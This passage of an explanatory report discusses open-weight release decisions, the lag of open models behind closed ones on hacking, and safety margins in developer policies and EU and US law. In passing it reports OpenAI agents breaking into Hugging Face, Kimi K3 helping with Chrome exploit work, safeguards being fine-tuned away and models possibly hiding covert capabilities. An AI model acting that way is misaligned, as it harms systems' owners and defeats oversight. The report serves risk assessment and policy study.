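In the worked decision, a result like this lowers *p*. If it halves the chance of a dangerous find from 2% to 1%, waiting avoids an expected harm of only 9, and publishing becomes the better choice. The developer only has to make a dangerous ability unlikely enough, not prove that it is absent, which is impossible.

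It is less clear how far OpenAI's test should lower *p*. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, and that they didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They also used simple scaffolds, which seems the most serious gap because Project Naptime had shown how much a better scaffold can improve a model's hacking. The team tried showing the model successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four points.

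The test also covered only two dangers, both of which OpenAI already suspected. The team left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because it thought the model was far from High there and that fine-tuning would make little difference. The procedure would have missed a harmful ability that nobody had thought of, just as ordinary tests do.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other models in the same way, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with models that nobody had pushed as far. Epoch AI's general index supports the view that gpt-oss added little. It gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8, against 145.8 for a version of Qwen3 published 11 days earlier, although the error ranges overlap and the index doesn't measure biology specifically.

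Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. They wanted developers to consider a model's total risk as well, because a series of small steps could take open models to High without any single release standing out. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that is 2 points better than the best open model at the time, each can truthfully say that it added very little, but together they have raised the best open model's score by 20 points. The researchers thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

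### How far behind are the open models?

If a developer withholds a model's weights, how much harm would still come through other models depends partly on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

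The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from work for a technically trained beginner to work for an expert. The second is a set of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. Attacking the main network, which has about 20 machines, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours.

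| Test | Open model | Months behind the closed models it matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 |
| 70 separate hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| 70 separate hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| 32-step network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's new range. This makes a steady trend harder to claim, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

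These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four months would be closer to eight. The post also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

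The gap also depends on the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Its safeguards never stopped it from helping with such attacks when the testers asked.

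AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### What a short lag means

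People who favour publishing see a lag of four to seven months as a reason not to worry much about any one release. A company that withholds a model can delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months, unless everyone else withholds theirs too. In the worked decision, the share of harm that would come through other models might then be 80% instead of 60%.

A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview this way. If open models had matched it on the day it was announced, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

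A short lag also means that a short wait loses little. Suppose a 20-week wait loses 10 of the invented units, so a two-week wait loses about 1. With the starting numbers, the two weeks are worthwhile if they reveal more than about 1 in 18 of the dangerous abilities that people would eventually find. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent its two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security companies, and remarks that both sides of the debate could cite the release as evidence. The wait probably helped with known weaknesses, but the Firefox experiment shows how much was left for others to try.

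The argument that others will publish anyway also depends on what a small number of companies do. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The lag is short because those companies keep publishing, and they may stop. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes a surprise Chinese proposal for export controls and thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. If it did, an American company that published a strong model could no longer argue that someone else would have done so within months.

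A developer that withholds its weights may still have them stolen, and rivals can train smaller models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that developers have asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they can work together against both threats. Kapoor and colleagues write that restrictions on who may download a model are also hard to enforce, citing Meta's 2023 release of LLaMA.

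Hosting is therefore not fully reversible either, and *h* should include the chance of a leak. But that chance would have to be high to change the decision. With the starting numbers, waiting still comes out ahead, 12.6 to 10, even with a 30% chance of a theft as harmful as publication. Theft is also usually less harmful than publication, since a thief who wants an advantage has reason to keep the weights private. Distillation may not copy everything, and The Decoder suggests that this could help explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks.

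The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours competition, proposes granting the exemption only to companies that publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Companies would publish late but dependably, so outsiders could plan around the releases. The institute admits that few models will be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, as the proposal requires.

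### What defenders and researchers gain

So far *D* has been a single number, but much of the disagreement is about its size. Some of the benefit of publishing weights is protection against misuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Philip Rathle, a technology executive at the database company Neo4j, said in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face turned to open models because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

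Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous abilities whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, since attackers could exploit the delay between the publication of a fix and the update reaching users. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue by showing that defenders need capable models during an attack, but a closed developer could also meet that need by giving them faster access.

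Openness has worked well in ordinary software because outsiders who can read a program spot its faults sooner, and its developers can repair them for everyone. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation applies this argument to open models, telling Cybernews that people can fix the weaknesses they can see. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails because a model's faults take longer to find and fix, the fixes are often not simple, and people running old versions may not install them. Someone running faulty software also usually wants the repair, since the fault puts them at risk, while someone using a model to attack others would rather keep the fault.

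The scientific benefits are harder to replace. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models calculate their answers. Researchers also need the same model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire hosted models. AISI warns that publishing models with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk of misuse, but it relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. Seger and colleagues would give researchers and auditors special access instead. That could work for a planned study, but it would not help an independent programmer who wants to try an idea over a weekend.

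### Who controls a model that can be withdrawn

If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide what everyone else may do with them. Kapoor and colleagues object to this even when the companies behave well, because a closed developer sets the limits of acceptable behaviour alone, while people who hold the weights can set their own. They also worry that if many products depend on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further and argues that government limits on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

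Cost also matters, because a lower price helps both businesses and criminals and so raises both *D* and *H*. Cybernews reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models could solve every time.

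Few people can run the largest models, so publishing weights spreads control less widely than it may seem. Seger and colleagues would rather spread control by giving the public a say in how companies develop and deploy models. Under that approach, a few companies would still hold the weights, and the public's say would depend on institutions that barely exist.

The impossibility of recalling open weights makes them dangerous, but it also protects the people who rely on them. AISI lists this as a benefit of open weights, because a provider can't change or withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Users of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, lost access when Anthropic switched it off in June 2026. If Beijing does restrict its open models, people abroad will still be able to run the versions they have.

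## How do developers and laws now allow for capabilities found later?

Several large developers and some governments now have written rules that account for what a model's first tests may have missed. The rules use four measures. A safety margin triggers protections before a model reaches the level its developer considers dangerous. Repeated testing can catch improvements since the last test. Monitoring after release tracks what people get the model to do. The power to restrict or withdraw a model makes it possible to act on a bad result.

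Most of these rules began as company policies. METR proposed the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve developers that had published such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical policy names a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the protections the company will have in place when a model reaches it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these policies.

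### How a margin and a testing interval fit together

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave more exact numbers than any version since. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed to perform as well without any improvements in technique. A better training method therefore counts as extra compute, much as it does in Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain.

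Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute level that concerned it.

If the dangerous level is *D*, the alarm goes off at *D*/6. A model just under the alarm passes the test, and the company can train it up to four times further before testing again. By then it has reached at most 4*D*/6, or two-thirds of *D*, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for anything the company failed to foresee.

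A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated, some of which were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute.

| Change after a model passes just under the alarm | Effective compute reached | Over the dangerous level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold further training | 0.67 *D* | No |
| An enhancement with a gain of 5, no further training | 0.83 *D* | No |
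| An enhancement with a gain of 10, no further training | 1.67 *D* | Yes |
| Fourfold further training and an enhancement with a gain of 2 | 1.33 *D* | Yes |

Anthropic covered part of this by testing models with the best elicitation methods it knew of. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could do the dangerous thing after extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Only techniques discovered after the test would then use up the margin.

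The policy had another safety margin in its test of whether a model could act on its own, for example by stealing login keys or spreading from one computer to another. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that people could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. The test triggered the alarm if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time would fail all ten tries about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so this margin was smaller than it looks.

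The 2023 text also covered late discoveries. If Anthropic learned that it had under-elicited a released model and that the model could pass the dangerous-capability tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected the sixfold buffer to usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

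### What Anthropic changed

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules and listed its shortfalls in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, which had been well known for two years, or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

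The company then loosened the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval pushed staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had replaced its earlier rule with one that was less exact but in one way stricter. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. The company used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. Its researchers had to test models without safety training and try the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to informally forecast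 how much results would improve before the next round.

Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Eight days after this version of the policy took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, without having established that the model needed them.

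Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and removed the numerical triggers. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes what the models can do, what protections are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2024–25 (versions 2.0 to 2.2) | 2026 (versions 3.0 to 3.4) |
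| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger for new tests | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | No compute trigger; a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Allowance for later gains | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts | Whatever the Risk Report argues |
| If a released model proves to be over a threshold | No new customers; extra safeguards in an emergency | Interim safeguards, or withdrawal if those fail | Disclosure in a Risk Report; no automatic restriction |

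The latest text I would call current is the July 2026 version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic commits to a delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

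Anthropic's reason is that a company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and an outside trust must approve the decision. That is a real check, but the board and the trust see only what the company has found.

Because the older rules contained numbers and dates, Anthropic could discover that it had broken them, as it did in 2024. Its explanation leaves out this advantage. It would be much harder to show that a Risk Report had allowed too little for later discoveries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, but listing this doesn't trigger any action.

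Anthropic can still act when no rule requires it to. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's rules changed in the same direction. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised early-warning tests with "an adequate safety buffer" below each critical capability level, its name for a dangerous threshold, but never said how large that buffer should be.

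In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the fixed intervals with regular testing and an "alert threshold", meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. It also committed to testing models with suitable scaffolds, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build. It could test more often, or lower the alert threshold, if progress made the buffer below the critical level look too small.

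Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, in April. It introduced a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas of risk. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying protections "before specific CCL thresholds are reached" (CCL stands for critical capability level). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

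OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version instead combines automated tests that staff can run often with rarer, more thorough "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes a line in which OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound". This line makes the argument that test results are lower bounds into company policy, but it doesn't specify how much capability above that bound the company should plan for.

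According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for a model that reaches its Critical threshold. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new evidence appears. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and management decides.

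OpenAI has allowed a margin by strengthening its safeguards early. It says it did so in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. In August 2026 it did the same for hacking, after preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

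### The EU's Code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classifies as having systemic risk. CSET explains that the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter concerns only this small group of companies, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

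Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to sort risks into tiers and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin that allows for the model improving after the assessment, tests failing to elicit everything, and people getting round the safeguards. This is the fullest list of reasons for a margin in any of these rules, but the Code does not set the margin's size. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, interprets the Code as requiring companies to quantify the margin in light of earlier gaps in testing, which leaves each company to choose its own figure.

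Signatories also have to keep assessing their models after release. They run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, collect reports from users, and give some independent evaluators free access to it. They update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think their case for safety no longer holds, for instance because new tools have made the model more capable. For their most capable models, they generally update it at least every six months. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they have to correct it, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

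Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the company withdraw or recall it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the four devices, this is the only one that allows a model to be withdrawn even if the developer doesn't agree that there is a problem.

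### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires companies to be open about their own rules. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework, including how they set thresholds and when they will revisit the framework, and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

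The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This turns a voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty, but it gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a commitment to careful judgment is much harder to break than a commitment to a sixfold buffer. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

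New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state sets its own safety margin or testing interval.

### A model that crosses the line six months later

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Before release, the model completes 48. The company hosts it on its own servers. Six months later, somebody publishes a better scaffold, and the same model completes 60 tasks with it.

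The first result gave little reassurance. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 48% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, even before considering better elicitation. The rules differ in how much weight they give this.

| Rules | At 48%, before release | At 60%, six months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Release, if 50% is the early alarm | Stop taking new customers and check existing uses |
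| Anthropic, May 2025 | Probably act as though the model is over the threshold | Add stronger safeguards, or withdraw the model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Assess the risk, with no fixed score | Cover the change in the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | The alert should already have gone off; draw up a response plan | Revise the plan |
| OpenAI | Treat 48% as a lower bound; no High safeguards strictly needed | Reopen the assessment; management decides |
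| EU Code | The margin should put the model in the higher tier | Update the report, then fix, restrict or withdraw |
| California | Publish a summary of the assessment | Follow the company's own framework |

Anthropic's May 2025 rule is the strictest at the time of release, because the company has almost no way to show that a model scoring 48% is far from the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 rule is the strictest six months after release, because it specified what the company had to do about customers without waiting for a further judgment.

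Under its current policy, Anthropic promises an extra analysis between Risk Reports if it releases a much more capable model or finds that an internal model poses much greater risks. This promise doesn't cover a public model that becomes more capable because somebody wrote a better scaffold. Anthropic might therefore disclose that change only in its next regular report, up to six months later, though it could act sooner.

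Under California law, a higher score is not by itself a safety incident, and an outsider's scaffold probably doesn't count as a modified version of the model. The company would not have to make a new report until it changed the model or somebody caused serious harm with it. In the EU, the Commission could evaluate the model with the new scaffold and order restrictions even if the company disagreed.

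All of these responses begin only when the company learns about the scaffold. If it retests every six months and a new technique appears at a random point in between, the next retest will start three months later on average, and up to six. The test took about a month under Anthropic's 2025 rules. Retesting also finds the improvement only if the testers use the new technique, and they may not, just as testers in 2024 left out step-by-step prompts.

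### Where the rules fail for open weights

If the company had published the weights, it could no longer use any response in the table that depends on hosting the model once the score reached 60%. It could still check public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, as the EU Code suggests, and retest the model so that it could warn defenders.

The developer then has to rely entirely on the safety margin, which has to last much longer. If, for illustration, new techniques doubled a model's effective compute every six months, a hosted model that the company retests every six months would need a margin of 2, while an open model that people use for three years would need a margin of 2^6, or 64. Real gains from different techniques overlap, so they may not keep multiplying, and a newer model may make the old one irrelevant sooner. But a margin designed for a hosted model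 is still too small for an open one.

Developers and regulators have partly recognised this. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if it released the weights of a model at its higher danger level, the required safety tests might be difficult or impossible to pass, because people could fine-tune the safeguards away. Anthropic has never set a separate margin for open weights, and it hosts its own models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's security duties last until the developer publicly releases the model or retires it. They end on release because there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

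The Commission's power to recall a model has the same limit. It could fine the developer and have the official download page taken down, but it could not remove copies people already have. For open weights, the decision that matters is the one made before release. To inform that decision for gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to fine-tune the model into its most dangerous form. None of these rules sets a numerical margin by which an open-weight model must fall below a threshold.
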